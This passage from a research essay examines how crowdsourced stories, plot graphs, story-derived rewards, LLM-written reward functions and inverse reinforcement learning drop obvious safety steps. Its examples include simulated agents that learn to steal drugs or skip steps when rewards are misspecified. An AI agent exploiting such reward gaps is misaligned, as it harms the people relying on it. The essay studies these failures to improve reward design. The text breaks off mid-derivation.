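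Some of the omissions may also be reasonable. The colonoscopy checklist includes removing polyps and an optional examination of the end of the small bowel. A surgeon whose patient had no polyps had little reason to mention removing them, but surgeons got credit only for what they said, which would make the omission rates too high.

A more serious problem makes the omission estimates too low. The standard list of steps comes from experts' accounts, so if every surgeon omits a step both when teaching and when interviewed, the step never reaches the list and its omission isn't counted. Reviewers from the same profession may miss it too. The curve showing how coverage grows as experts are added has the same flaw if its 100% mark is everything the whole group mentioned, because the last expert will then appear to complete the list no matter how many steps they all missed.

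The pattern in the surgical findings is more likely to hold in the kitchen than the rate of omission. Like surgeons, tea-makers are likely to be worse at describing technique and judgement than at naming the main actions. But if someone asks, they should find it easy to supply the steps they thought too obvious to mention. The surgeons were teaching a beginner and had good reason to state the obvious, so the gaps they left may be harder to fill than those in an ordinary recipe.

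Sullivan and colleagues used surgeons from their own hospital and acknowledge that others might have given different results. The choice of experts would also matter for a task like making tea. Six people who use electric kettles could agree on a detailed, carefully checked list of steps that omits turning off the gas, which someone with a gas stove would need to do.

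## Merging many accounts of the same event

The surgical studies merged the accounts of three to six experts. Anonymous members of the public charge much less, so researchers can afford dozens of their accounts. For *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence* (2012), Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk about $0.60 a story and collected 30 accounts of eating at a fast-food restaurant and 68 of taking a date to a movie. They wanted software to learn from these stories how such occasions usually go, so that it could tell and understand stories and eventually take part in everyday situations. They commissioned new stories partly because existing texts are written for people who know the routine and may leave out its standard events.

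Li and colleagues sorted the stories' sentences by hand and found 21 different events in the restaurant stories and 56 in the movie-date stories. The stories averaged 7.6 sentences for the restaurant and 11 for the movie date. If each sentence describes one event, a typical story covers at most 36% of the restaurant events and 20% of the movie-date events. Some of the missing events aren't omissions, since eating inside and using the drive-through are alternatives. But merging clearly produces a fuller list than one person's account. The merged restaurant routine even includes clearing away the trash after eating, a step that can be skipped.

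### How Scheherazade builds a plot graph

Li and colleagues' program, Scheherazade, turns a set of stories in very simple prose into a plot graph. The workers who wrote the stories had to describe one activity per sentence with one verb, avoid conditionals and call the characters by name, as in "John stands in line. John orders food."

The program then groups sentences that seem to describe the same event. It compares their grammar and the meanings of their words, so that ordering food and ordering a burger end up close together. It also compares their positions in their stories, because a couple at the movies may wait in line once for tickets and again for popcorn. A group must reach a minimum size to count as an event. The program treats sentences that join no group as outliers and leaves the events they describe out of the graph.

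Next, the program works out the order of events by counting. Suppose three stories mention both buying tickets and finding seats, and all three put the tickets first. If the order were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 8, so the program gives "tickets before seats" a confidence of 0.875. With only one such story, the confidence is 0.5. The program accepts an order if its confidence exceeds a threshold, which Li and colleagues usually set at about 0.7. It then restores some weaker links that bring the distances between events in the graph closer to the average distances in the stories.

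In *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives*, Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl (2012) added two features, using 60 stories about a bank robbery. The first, mutual exclusion, marks events that can't happen in the same story, such as the robber handing the teller a note and the robber pulling out a gun. The second labels events as optional. The program normally assumes that an earlier event has to happen before a later one can, so if the two are also mutually exclusive, the later one can never happen. The program then makes both events optional, unless the graph contains another route to the later one.

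"Optional" therefore has a narrow meaning in a plot graph. Turning off the gas isn't optional just because only a few people mention it. If the graph places it before washing the cup, the gas must be turned off in a generated story before anyone washes the cup. But a story stops once it reaches a final event, so if drinking the tea and turning off the gas are both final events, the story can end with the gas on.

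Li and colleagues also used the program to generate new stories. In *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (2013), they reported that these were comparable in quality to simple stories written by untrained people. This comparison is a reasonable test of a story generator, but if the human stories omit a safety step, the generated ones can omit it too and still do well.

### How accurate the events and their order were

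Li and colleagues compared the program's groups of sentences with the ones they had made by hand.

| | Restaurant | Movie date |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 30 | 68 |
| Events found by hand | 21 | 56 |
| Precision | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Recall | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Purity | 0.84 | 0.72 |

Precision falls when the program groups sentences about different events, and recall falls when it fails to group sentences about the same event. Purity is the share of sentences that belong to the main event in their group. Recall is the weakest score in both columns because Li and colleagues deliberately made the program cautious, which reduced the mixing of different events but left many sentences out of the groups. The movie-date stories were harder to sort because their language was more varied and colloquial, and they included events that few people mentioned, such as John and Sally hugging.

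More events disappear when the program orders them. To test this stage separately, Li and colleagues gave the program the groups they had made by hand. The movie-date stories had 56 groups, but the published graph shows only 33 events. Li and colleagues explain that rare events drop out because the program can't order them confidently enough.

They then asked 144 workers to check 59 pairs of events from the movie-date graph. For each pair, the workers said which event was more likely to come first, or that they couldn't tell. They agreed with the graph 70% of the time when it put one event directly before the other, but only 28% of the time when it left the order open, which is below the 33% expected from random answers. The percentages also imply that the workers were unanimous about 12 of the ordered pairs, agreeing with the graph on all of them, and about five of the unordered pairs, agreeing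 with it on only one.

So the program rarely gets the order of two steps wrong, but it often fails to find that they have one. In the kitchen, the graph might include both boiling the water and turning off the gas but have no link from the first to the second. A robot could then turn off the gas before boiling the water.

Li and colleagues partly blame a lack of data about the beginning and end of the date, because people start and stop their stories at different points. When they removed those events, agreement on unordered pairs rose from 28% to 33%, but agreement on ordered pairs fell from 70% to 60%. This gives their explanation only mixed support.

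### The chance that a rarely mentioned step survives

A step's mention rate is the share of accounts that include it. Suppose the rate is *p*, a researcher collects *n* independent accounts, and the program needs at least *k* mentions to recognise an event. The number of mentions follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin, so the probability that the step survives is

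P(survives) = 1 − Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k − 1

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* accounts out of *n*. For the bank robbery, Li and colleagues used 60 stories and a minimum group size of four. They don't give a minimum size for the restaurant or the movie date, so *k* = 4 is only illustrative for other tasks. With these settings, the formula gives:

| Mention rate | At least one person mentions the step | At least four people do, so it survives |
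|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 70% | 3% |
| 5% | 95% | 35% |
| 10% | over 99% | 86% |
| 20% | over 99% | over 99% |

At a mention rate of 2%, the step has a 70% chance of appearing in at least one collected story but only a 3% chance of getting into the graph, so the program usually discards it even when a story includes it.

These figures hold only if the program recognises every mention. If a step had a 5% mention rate and the program failed to group 40% of the sentences about it, the effective rate would be 3% and the step's chance of survival would fall from 35% to about 11%. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in the bank-robbery graph by manually correcting the groups.

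Lowering *k* to 1 would keep everything that anyone mentioned, including every odd detail. In 36 stories about making coffee that Scheherazade's developers collected, 42% of the sentences belonged to no recurring event. Some of these may have been real steps that only one or two people thought to mention, but the program can't separate them from the rest. Using a minimum size assumes that people mention important events more often than unimportant ones. This works for hugging on a movie date, which few people mention because it isn't a standard part of the evening. But the minimum also excludes steps that few people mention because everyone takes them for granted, since a count of mentions can't distinguish the two cases.

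Collecting more stories helps if *k* stays at four. A step with a 2% mention rate needs about 330 stories for a 90% chance of being kept. These would cost about $200 at the price Li and colleagues paid, which is cheap for a household robot that many people will use. However, the extra stories also make odd details more likely to reach four mentions, so someone would have to check a longer list of doubtful events.

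Merging accounts does not help recover a step that nobody mentions. If the probability *p* that an account mentions the step is 0, the probability that at least one of *n* accounts mentions it is 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ = 0, whether *n* is 60 or 60,000.

### When people leave out the same steps

The formula also assumes that accounts are independent. As with the surgeons, that is unlikely, especially if everyone received the same request.

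Suppose a researcher is choosing how to word a request for tea-making stories. With half of the possible wordings, 10% of people mention turning off the gas, and with the other half, nobody does. The average mention rate is 5%. If the researcher picks a wording at random and collects 60 stories, the step has a 43% chance of being kept, slightly better than the 35% in the table. With 200 stories, the formula for independent accounts would give 99%, but the actual chance is only 50%, because collecting more stories doesn't help if the wording never leads people to mention the step. In this example, 100 stories from each of two very different requests would be better than 200 from one.

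Where people end their stories can have a similar effect. If everyone described what happened after the tea was ready, and 10% mentioned the gas, that step would have an 86% chance of being kept when 60 stories were merged. If two thirds of the writers stopped once the tea was ready, only 3.3% would mention the gas, and the chance would fall to 14%. Asking people to continue until they leave the kitchen might therefore recover more safety steps than collecting more stories that end at the first sip.

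Asking people to include every step seems to be less effective. In early trials of Scheherazade, people describing a restaurant visit tended to mention either finding a table or sitting down, but not both. The developers later added this pair to the instructions as an example of steps to include, but this had limited success.

Having people review the merged result can reintroduce omissions. In one evaluation, judges edited bank-robbery stories that Scheherazade had generated, to make them more coherent. Two events, waiting in line and opening the door, accounted for 64.5% of the deletions. They had appeared in only 6 and 9 of the 60 original stories, respectively. The judges had good reason to cut dull material, since they were improving stories rather than checking instructions for a robot. But if a developer reviewed a robot's instructions in the same way, the review could remove ordinary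 steps that the merging had recovered.

### When an omission looks like a choice

A second problem arises when people mention finding a table or sitting down, but not both. If the two steps rarely appear in the same story, a program may treat them as alternatives and rule out sitting down for a customer who has found a table.

Scheherazade looks for alternatives by measuring mutual information, which is how much the presence or absence of one event in a story reveals about the presence or absence of another. For each of the four combinations (both events, only the first, only the second, neither), the program compares the observed share of stories, *p*(a, b), with the share expected if the events were unrelated, *p*(a)*p*(b). It then adds up

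MI = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

and marks the events as mutually exclusive if the total is above a threshold and the presence of one tends to go with the absence of the other. Li and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05 for the bank robbery. With 60 stories and natural logarithms, some possible cases work out as follows:

| Stories that mention each event | Stories that mention both | Mutual information | Marked as alternatives? |
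|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.011 | No |
| 12 | 0 | 0.051 | Yes |
| 12 | 1 | 0.012 | No |
| 20 | 0 | 0.174 | Yes |

The threshold thus keeps the program from treating very rare steps as alternatives. If two steps appear in six stories each and never together, six is too few to rule out coincidence. False alternatives become possible at about 12 mentions each. Two unrelated steps that each appear in 12 of the 60 stories have about a 5% chance of never appearing together, and a graph with 31 events has 465 pairs to check, so a few false alternatives could arise by chance. The problem is more serious when mentioning one step makes the other seem unnecessary, as with the table, because extra stories would then strengthen the false pattern.

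One of the movie-date graphs marks John meeting Sally at the theatre and going home as mutually exclusive, although people do go home after meeting at a theatre. The error probably arose because some writers left out the journey home. Those who began the date at the theatre usually ended the story with the couple saying goodbye, while those who had John pick Sally up tended to describe the journey home as well.

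Li and colleagues acknowledge that some exclusions in the bank-robbery graph are too strict, including one between the robber demanding money and the teller giving him the bag. They expect that most players of an interactive story won't notice a missing choice. For a robot, the missing choice could be a safety step. The error can also spread, because when an event happens, the program removes every event that excludes it, then any later events that depended entirely on them.

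### Lining accounts up side by side

Regneri, Koller and Pinkal (2010), linguists at Saarland University, merged accounts differently. In *Learning Script Knowledge with Web Experiments*, they asked online volunteers to describe the events in everyday situations. They then used multiple sequence alignment, a method biologists use to compare strings of DNA, to build a graph of the events and their order. Their system performed better than the two simpler methods they compared it with.

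Alignment places matching steps in the same row while keeping each account in its original order. It leaves a gap where an account has no match. Three invented accounts of making tea might line up like this:

| First account | Second account | Third account |
|---|---|---|
| Boil some water | Put the kettle on | Heat the water |
| (gap) | (gap) | Turn off the gas |
| Put a tea bag in a cup | (gap) | Add a tea bag |
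| Pour the water on | Fill the cup | Pour it in |

This layout shows where each account has a gap, and counting the filled cells in a row gives that step's mention rate. Turning off the gas has a rate of one in three. A researcher could mark that row as uncertain instead of discarding it, then find out why the other two people left the step out. The alignment can't show the reason, and if nobody mentions the gas, it has no row.

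A larger collection of accounts makes the rates more reliable. DeScript, which researchers at the same university released in 2016, has about 100 accounts for each of 40 everyday situations. If a program applied Scheherazade's minimum of four mentions to 100 independent accounts, it would have a 74% chance of keeping a step with a 5% mention rate, up from 35% with 60 accounts. For a step with a 2% mention rate, the chance would still be only 14%.

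### Filling gaps in a new story

A merged graph can also help fill the gaps in a single account, as in Purdy and Riedl's program. They tested it on 2,000 stories generated from two of Scheherazade's graphs, one for the restaurant and one for the bank robbery, with events removed at random. The program had to put each missing event into one of four categories, ranging from certain to unlikely.

To score their faster program's answers, Purdy and Riedl had a slower program list every story that each graph allowed and count how often the missing event occurred in the stories that fitted. The restaurant graph allowed 21,016 stories. The bank-robbery graph allowed over 30 million, too many to work through, so they removed six events to reduce the number to 127,116. The faster program chose the same category as the full count 74% of the time for the restaurant and 70% for the bank robbery, compared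 with 25% expected from choosing at random.

These are good results for a shortcut, but they provide little evidence about omissions in human accounts. Purdy and Riedl removed events from stories that the graph itself had generated, so every missing event was already in the graph. They did not test steps that all the original writers had left out, or that Scheherazade had discarded because they had too few mentions. They also removed events at random, whereas people mostly omit obvious steps. Finally, they skipped matching human sentences to events so that differences in wording would not affect the results.

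Even the full count is a questionable measure of how often people do something, because it gives every possible story equal weight. Suppose a graph allows ten orders of events for customers who eat inside and two for those who use the drive-through. If a story doesn't reveal which the customer did, the count gives eating inside a probability of 10/12, or 83%, even if half of the original writers described the drive-through.

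Errors in the graph also affect the program's inferences. After listing the events that might have happened, the program removes any that the graph marks as incompatible with an event in the story. If the graph wrongly treats finding a table and sitting down as alternatives, the program will infer from a story in which John finds a table that he didn't sit down. Purdy and Riedl's full count can't reveal such errors because it relies on the same graph.

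## Rewards built from crowdsourced stories

A plot graph shows how an occasion usually goes, but it doesn't reward a machine for acting that way. Riedl and Harrison (2016), in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, proposed converting merged stories into a reward function. Their system, Quixote, trains an agent (a program that chooses actions) by trial and error to follow the stories that Scheherazade's graph allows. Georgia Tech's announcement of the same name (2016) gives the example of a robot fetching a prescription. If the robot is rewarded only for speed, it will learn to rob the pharmacy, whereas rewards based on stories should teach it to wait in line and pay.

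Riedl and Harrison hoped that stories would teach an agent a culture's tacit values, but people rarely spell these out. In *Towards Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) acknowledge that storytellers commonly skip steps. The researchers expected merging the stories to fill some of the gaps and reinforcement learning to fill the rest. The university went further in its announcement, claiming that the method could "uncover all possible steps in a given scenario". Merging can't recover steps that nobody mentions, so the agent has to find those by trial and error.

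### From a tree of stories to points

Quixote arranges the stories in a tree, adding them one at a time. A new story follows an existing path for as long as its events match, then starts a branch of its own. Suppose a graph allows only two stories about tea:

- boil the water, add the tea bag, pour, drink
- boil the water, add the tea bag, pour, turn off the gas, drink

These share a path as far as pouring, where the tree forks.

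The agent starts training at the root of the tree. When it takes an action that matches one of the next events, it earns a reward and moves to that event. It loses 1 point for any other action. In this example, after pouring, the agent can earn a reward by either drinking the tea or turning off the gas. If it drinks first, it reaches the end of a path and would lose a point for turning off the gas afterwards.

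The agent's state includes its position in the tree. Otherwise, an agent rewarded with points for entering a building could walk in and out forever, earning more each time.

Harrison and Riedl don't expect the agent to act out every story. The tree sets out a range of acceptable behaviour, and the agent picks whatever earns the most reward in its environment. It can even leave the tree if a shortcut earns more. The agent can therefore learn to omit a step that was kept during merging and has its own place in the tree.

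### Pharmacy World

Harrison and Riedl first tried the method in Pharmacy World, a simulated grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring home drugs, preferably strong ones, which require both money and a prescription. Weak drugs require only money. A medical examination fails to produce a prescription a quarter of the time. The agent can also steal what it needs.

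The tree had 827 nodes and was built from 213 stories. Harrison and Riedl generated the stories from a plot graph they drew by hand, rather than collecting them from a crowd. Nobody had a chance to leave out an obvious step, so the study could not test the effect of natural omissions.

After 200,000 practice attempts, the agent went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong drugs and went home. If the clinic's examination failed, it still went to the bank next and then tried the doctor. If that failed too, it bought the weak drugs.

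The graph has an event for withdrawing money but none for asking the bank teller for it. In this case, the agent learned the missing step by trial and error. It lost a point for asking, but it could not make the withdrawal otherwise.

In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl asked 83 people to watch pairs of replays and pick the more humanlike agent. Each pair showed Quixote's agent and either a baseline agent, rewarded only for getting home with drugs, or a "human" agent that copied what the majority of three human players had done.

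| Opponent | Examinations | Quixote more humanlike | Opponent more humanlike | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Succeed | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| Baseline | First fails | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Baseline | Both fail | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| Human | Succeed | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| Human | First fails | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Human | Both fail | 8 | 20 | 5 |

Viewers preferred Quixote's agent to the baseline in 74 of 108 comparisons, but to the human agent in only 14 of 91. These judgements are noisy, since 12 of 33 viewers preferred one of the Quixote and human agents even when the examinations succeeded and the two behaved identically. When an examination failed, the human agent kept trying to get a prescription before going to the bank, while Quixote's agent stopped at the bank on the way. In that case viewers were reacting to the order of the errands, since neither agent left one out.

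### Deleting an event from the tree

Another experiment by Harrison and colleagues came closer to testing an omitted step. They expected some story events to have no counterpart among an agent's actions, so they deleted single events from the tree and retrained the agent. The agent still behaved acceptably after most deletions, but it stole when the deleted event was withdrawing money, buying strong drugs or buying weak drugs.

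This happens because each action loses a point unless it earns a reward. Buying drugs takes two actions, asking and paying, while stealing them takes one. If paying earns a reward of *r*, buying scores *r* − 1 and stealing scores −1, so the agent buys. Once the event is gone, paying also loses a point, so buying scores −2, which is lower than the −1 for stealing.

Deleting "go to bank" would presumably not cause the same harm, because the agent can't withdraw money without going there. But it can get home with the drugs without paying. The payment step in Schank's restaurant script can be skipped in the same way.

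A related failure arose when Harrison and colleagues used software to match story events to actions. The software matched "buy strong drugs" to both purchasing the drugs and picking them up without paying. If both actions earn the same reward, the agent always scores one point more by picking the drugs up because it doesn't have to ask for them first. The agent stole unless the reward for purchasing was high enough to make up for the extra action. An agent can therefore skip even a step that every storyteller mentions if the software confuses it with a quicker one.

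### Robbery World

For real stories, *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) used the 60 accounts of a bank robbery that Li and colleagues had collected. Cleaning and merging them produced about 350,000 possible plots, most of which differed only slightly in the order of events. Harrison and Riedl built a simulated bank with 97 possible actions and trained a single policy to control John the robber, Sally the teller and the police.

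The first tests did not use the stories. When the only reward was for reaching an ending, the police arrived immediately and arrested John before he had taken anything. When the reward was for John leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and left without interacting with anyone.

They then matched events in the stories to actions by comparing the meanings of their words, which gave each event-action pair a similarity score. They removed any event that scored below a threshold for every action. A matched action earned 2 points multiplied by its similarity score, and every other action received a penalty of 1 point.

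| Threshold | Plots left | Nodes in the tree | What the characters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | Many different events counted as done when John showed Sally his gun |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Much the same as when the researchers matched events by hand |
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | The robbery went ahead without the police |

At 0.7, the software found no match for Sally taking money from the register or for the police arriving, so neither action earned a reward, but the characters still performed both. At 0.8, it found no match for any event involving the police, and the learned behaviour no longer included them.

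The distinction between required and skippable steps fits this difference well, judging by the rules of the simulation. Sally can't hand over money that is still in the register, and the police start outside the scene, so they have to arrive before they can arrest anyone. If the handover and the arrest still earned rewards at 0.7, the agent could reach them only through the unrewarded actions. At 0.8, no remaining reward depended on the police, and the scenario can end without them when John leaves with the money.

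The reward for a later event must also outweigh the penalties for the required steps leading to it. An event that barely clears the 0.7 threshold earns 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 points. With one unrewarded action on the way, the agent gains 0.4 points overall, before any discount for delay. With two, it loses 0.6 points and would have a reason to look for a route or ending with a smaller penalty.

Harrison and Riedl call all these results consistent with the training stories because each sequence of events matched one of the plots, although they concede that the behaviour at 0.6 was erratic and would probably look unnatural to people. But they compared the agent's behaviour with stories from which the matching software had already removed events. At 0.8, those stories had no matched events for the police, so a robbery without police passes the test. The test checks whether the agent follows the tree,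 so it can't detect events missing from the tree.

### Which gaps trial and error fills

When Harrison and Riedl argued that reinforcement learning would fill gaps in stories, they mainly meant steps that storytellers omit because they don't know the agent's surroundings. For example, a storyteller may write "John entered the bank" when the agent has to cross several squares of a grid to get there. Trial and error works well for these steps and for any other unmentioned step that a later reward depends on. It even supplies some steps that the overall goal doesn't require, such as asking the teller for money, if the stories attach a reward to the next step.

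It doesn't supply a step that nothing later depends on, such as turning off the gas after the tea is made. It also doesn't help with a step that has an easier substitute, such as paying when the agent can steal.

*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) objects that stories may not be detailed enough for complicated behaviour such as driving. This is less of a problem for steering, which an agent has to learn to reach its destination, than for checking the mirrors, which a driver can usually skip and still arrive.

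### When a reward depends on the mention rate

In Pharmacy World, an event's reward was 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that included it. Harrison and Riedl reasoned that people more often include the events that matter most to how a story turns out. That is plausible for withdrawing money on a trip to the pharmacy, but Grice's maxim suggests that people tend to leave out obvious steps, even when those steps matter to the outcome.

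The researchers didn't work out what the rule does to a step that few people mention, but it is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent is making dinner and could wash its hands first. Washing earns 10*p* points, where *p* is the share of stories that mention it. Getting to the sink and back takes three other actions, which lose 1 point each, so the detour is worth 10*p* − 3 points.

| Mention rate | Reward for washing | Cost of the detour | Net | What the agent learns |
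|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 3 | +3 | To wash |
| 30% | 3 | 3 | 0 | Either |
| 5% | 0.5 | 3 | −2.5 | To skip washing |

The break-even point is 30%, or in general the penalty for the detour divided by the base reward. So an agent could learn to skip hand-washing even though the step appears in the stories and still has its own node in the tree after the merging.

This calculation assumes that the tree also has a branch without hand-washing. If every branch includes it, the agent has to wash its hands before it can earn anything for the later events. It will then do so even at a mention rate of 5%, as long as those events earn it more than 2.5 points. Steps in the middle of a plot graph are often protected in this way, but a final step, such as turning off the gas after making tea, may not be.

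The rule also makes the losses from merging worse. With 60 stories and a minimum of four mentions, a step with just enough mentions to enter the graph has a mention rate of 6.7% and a reward of 0.67 points, which is less than the penalty for one extra action. A designer could raise the base reward, but would have to set it above 60 to get hand-washing done at a mention rate of 5%. The agent would then also take as many extra actions for any odd detail that 5% of storytellers included.

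Neither study applied the rule to real mention rates. In Pharmacy World, an event's share depended on how many of the 213 generated stories contained it. Robbery World used human-written stories, but its weights came from word similarity. The rule's effect on steps that people seldom mention has therefore been calculated but not observed.

A learner could instead treat an unmentioned step as uncertain. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot looks for features of a task that its teaching leaves underspecified, then asks the person about them. However, the robot starts with a list of candidate features, so it can ask about hand-washing only if that is already on the list.

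### Learning from a single story

Riedl later worked on *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a simpler method that doesn't count mentions. It gives the agent one story and assumes that the story is incomplete. Software turns the story into a set of short facts, such as "you drink coffee" or "you are in the kitchen". The agent keeps a similar set of facts about its world and earns a bonus, on top of the game's score, whenever it makes one of the story's facts true. The method ignores the order of events and leaves the agent to discover which have to come first.

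Peng and colleagues tested this in text games, where the player reads descriptions and types short commands. In *9:05*, the goal is to go to work, and one person's story included eating a Pop-Tart and showering first. In two other games, the agent had to buy clothes or see a doctor.

| Game | Steps without a story | Steps with a story | Wins without a story | Wins with a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
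| *9:05* | 7.25 | 16.30 | 100% | 100% |
| Shopping | 6.30 | 12.35 | 100% | 100% |
| Doctor | 14.30 | 19.15 | 95% | 95% |

The agents won equally often, so the extra steps weren't necessary for winning. For example, an agent without a story bought clothes straight away, while one with a story examined them and tried them on first. Mentioning an optional step even once can be enough for an agent to do it. In *9:05*, 64% of the people who compared the two agents thought the one with a story showed more common sense, and 9% preferred the other.

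The method does nothing to encourage a skippable step that the story leaves out. The person's story for *9:05* goes from the shower to work without mentioning clothes, so getting dressed earns no explicit reward. Peng and colleagues' automatic measure of common sense wouldn't reveal the gap either, since it adds up the bonuses the agent earned during the test.

They also had ChatGPT write the stories. Its version of the morning included a shower, getting dressed, checking for the wallet and keys, and a cup of coffee, which the game doesn't have. A language model can thus mention skippable steps when asked to describe a routine. The prompt helped here by including the opening scene, which mentions a bathroom, a wallet and keys.

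### Rewards written by language models

Newer systems have a language model write the reward function as code instead of using stories. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) treats Eureka as the standard example. In Eureka, a model reads the simulator's code and a task description, then writes a reward function. The system trains a policy with that function, gives the model a summary of how training went, and repeats the process with the more promising versions. On a set of 29 simulated tasks, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts 83% of the time.

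The model could add a reward for an unmentioned step based on what it has learned about how people usually do the task. But Eureka also relies on a separate score of each policy's performance. If that score measures only whether the tea gets made, a reward for turning off the gas does not raise it, so the search does not select for that reward.

A model can use background knowledge to restore an unstated requirement to a reward, but it can also add requirements that the task doesn't have. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a model had to write a reward for making a simulated body walk. It wasn't shown the simulator's own reward and had to decide which of four available measurements mattered. It correctly chose forward speed, uprightness and torso height. But it also penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, neither of which is a mistake in the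 task, and the resulting function partly rewarded standing still.

A more detailed task description doesn't always help. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) compares long and short descriptions of a task for a simulated humanoid. With the short one, the coding system Codex formulated the learning problem successfully in 7 of 10 trials, far more than with the long one. The paper suggests that a short description may leave a strong system free to use its general knowledge of walking, while a long one can introduce distractions. Two of the other systems failed in all ten trials with the short description. Walking also suits the use of general knowledge because a body that falls over makes no progress, so the error soon shows up in training.

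*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about skippable requirements. The researchers trained agents on tasks with an extra rule that the agents could break and still succeed. In a simulated rescue, the rule was to keep out of hazardous zones while carrying supplies. In a simulated kitchen, it was to stay away from a stool while fetching or delivering eggs. No policy trained with a reward for the task alone followed either rule perfectly. When the researchers stated the rule and a language model wrote a reward for it, 77% of the successful policies in the rescue and 75% in the kitchen followed it perfectly.

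Stating the rule wasn't always enough. Those figures come from rewards that could use the agent's current subtask. When the model had to write a simpler reward without that information, none of the successful kitchen policies followed the rule perfectly. The code penalised being near the stool only when the agent picked up or put down an egg, and the agent ignored the stool on the way.

No language model helped write the rewards for the agents with only a task reward, so those agents don't show what a model would do if nobody stated the rule. A direct test would give a model the task without the rule and check whether it adds a penalty for hazardous zones. A model might well add that penalty unprompted, but it is unlikely to add one for going near a particular stool.

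A system can also check the behaviour that training produces. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a four-legged robot told to trot might pull itself along on its front legs and drag its hind legs, yet earn a high reward for moving forward. In the paper's system, a language model first expands the request into a fuller specification that includes likely failures. After each round of training, another model analyses videos of the robot and lists what still looks wrong, and the system revises the reward.

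Across seven walking and running tasks, a video model rated how well the results matched the request, giving them an average of 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the best of five rival methods. But on a measure based on foot contacts, two of the rivals did better at making a simulated ant-like robot creep or walk sideways.

This approach is promising for omitted steps because watching the robot may reveal a fault that the reward does not capture. Dragging legs are easy to see, though, and the word "trot" already implies how the legs should move. In a video of someone making tea, the hob may be out of view, or the recording may stop when the cup is full. The video model also judges the behaviour against the expanded specification, so either the language model that writes the specification would have to mention the gas, or the video model would have to flag it unprompted.

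Some later systems use a structure much like Quixote's tree. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) has a language model divide a task into short subtasks and write a reward for each. If the model lists only boiling the water, adding the tea bag and pouring, none of the subtask rewards will cover turning off the gas.

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) warns that language models can write reward functions that sound plausible but are wrong or unsafe, and recommends having another model check them or requiring a person's approval. A reviewer can see a faulty line in the code, but to notice that a line about the gas is missing, they have to compare the code with their own idea of how to make tea, which may also leave out the gas.

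## Inferring a reward from demonstrations with a step missing

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from recordings of what people do, whereas story-based rewards start from what people say. It treats a missing step as a sign that the step wasn't worth the effort. A model with one optional step is enough to show how large the resulting error can be.

### A demonstrator who usually takes the better action

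A learner that expected people to act perfectly could not make sense of a single slip. Most methods therefore assume that people take better actions more often. In the version called Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person takes action *a* in situation *s* is proportional to

exp(b · Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking the action and choosing well afterwards, and *b* measures how reliably they pick the better option. With *b* at 0 they choose at random, and with a large *b* they almost always choose the best action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, list this among the three most common models in the field.

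Suppose that turning off the gas after making tea has value *w* and costs effort *c*. Doing it is worth *w* − *c*, and skipping it is worth 0, so

P(do) = exp(b(w − c)) / [exp(b(w − c)) + exp(0)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(w − c)))

If the value equals the cost, people do the step half the time. If *b* is 1 and the value exceeds the cost by 3, they do it 95% of the time.

The learner runs this formula backwards. If *k* of *n* recordings contain the step, their likelihood is P(do)ᵏ(1 − P(do))ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is highest when P(do) = k/n. Solving for the value gives

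estimated w = c + (1/b) ln[k / (n − k)]

### Two recordings out of twenty

Let *b* and *c* both be 1, and suppose that 2 of 20 recordings show a hand turning the knob. The estimated value is 1 + ln(2/18), or about −1.2. If the tea-makers actually turned off the gas 19 times, but the camera pointed at the worktop and missed 17 of them, the correct estimate is 1 + ln(19/1), or about 3.9.

A value of −1.2 means people would rather have the gas on, even if turning it off took no effort. The robot should turn off the gas under the right value, because doing so gains 3.9 − 1 = 2.9 points. Under the wrong value, turning it off loses 2.2 points, so the best policy is to leave it on.

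Inferring a reward can be worse than copying in this respect. A policy that copied the recorded frequencies would still turn off the gas in one attempt out of ten, while one that maximises the inferred reward would never turn it off.

The change happens when the step appears in fewer than half the recordings, whatever the value of *b*. If *b* were 5, the estimate would be 0.56, positive but still less than the cost. This agrees with a general result Skalse and Abate cite from their earlier work, that under the Boltzmann model, misjudging *b* alone doesn't change how the inferred reward ranks policies. The assumed cost matters more because the recordings determine only *w* − *c*, so the estimate of −1.2 depends on the assumed cost of 1.

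If no recording shows the step, the formula has no finite answer, because lowering the value always improves the fit slightly. A designer can fix this by adding a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before the learner sees any recordings. With a bell-shaped prior centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 3, twenty recordings without the step give a value of about −3.1.

### When the recording misses what people did

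The model above has no way to represent a camera that misses things. To add one, let *p* be the share of occasions on which people really do the step, and *r* the recording rate, which is the chance that a step they do appears in the recording. Assuming that each miss is independent and that the camera never shows a step that didn't happen, the step appears with probability *rp*. The likelihood of the recordings becomes

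(rp)ᵏ(1 − rp)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

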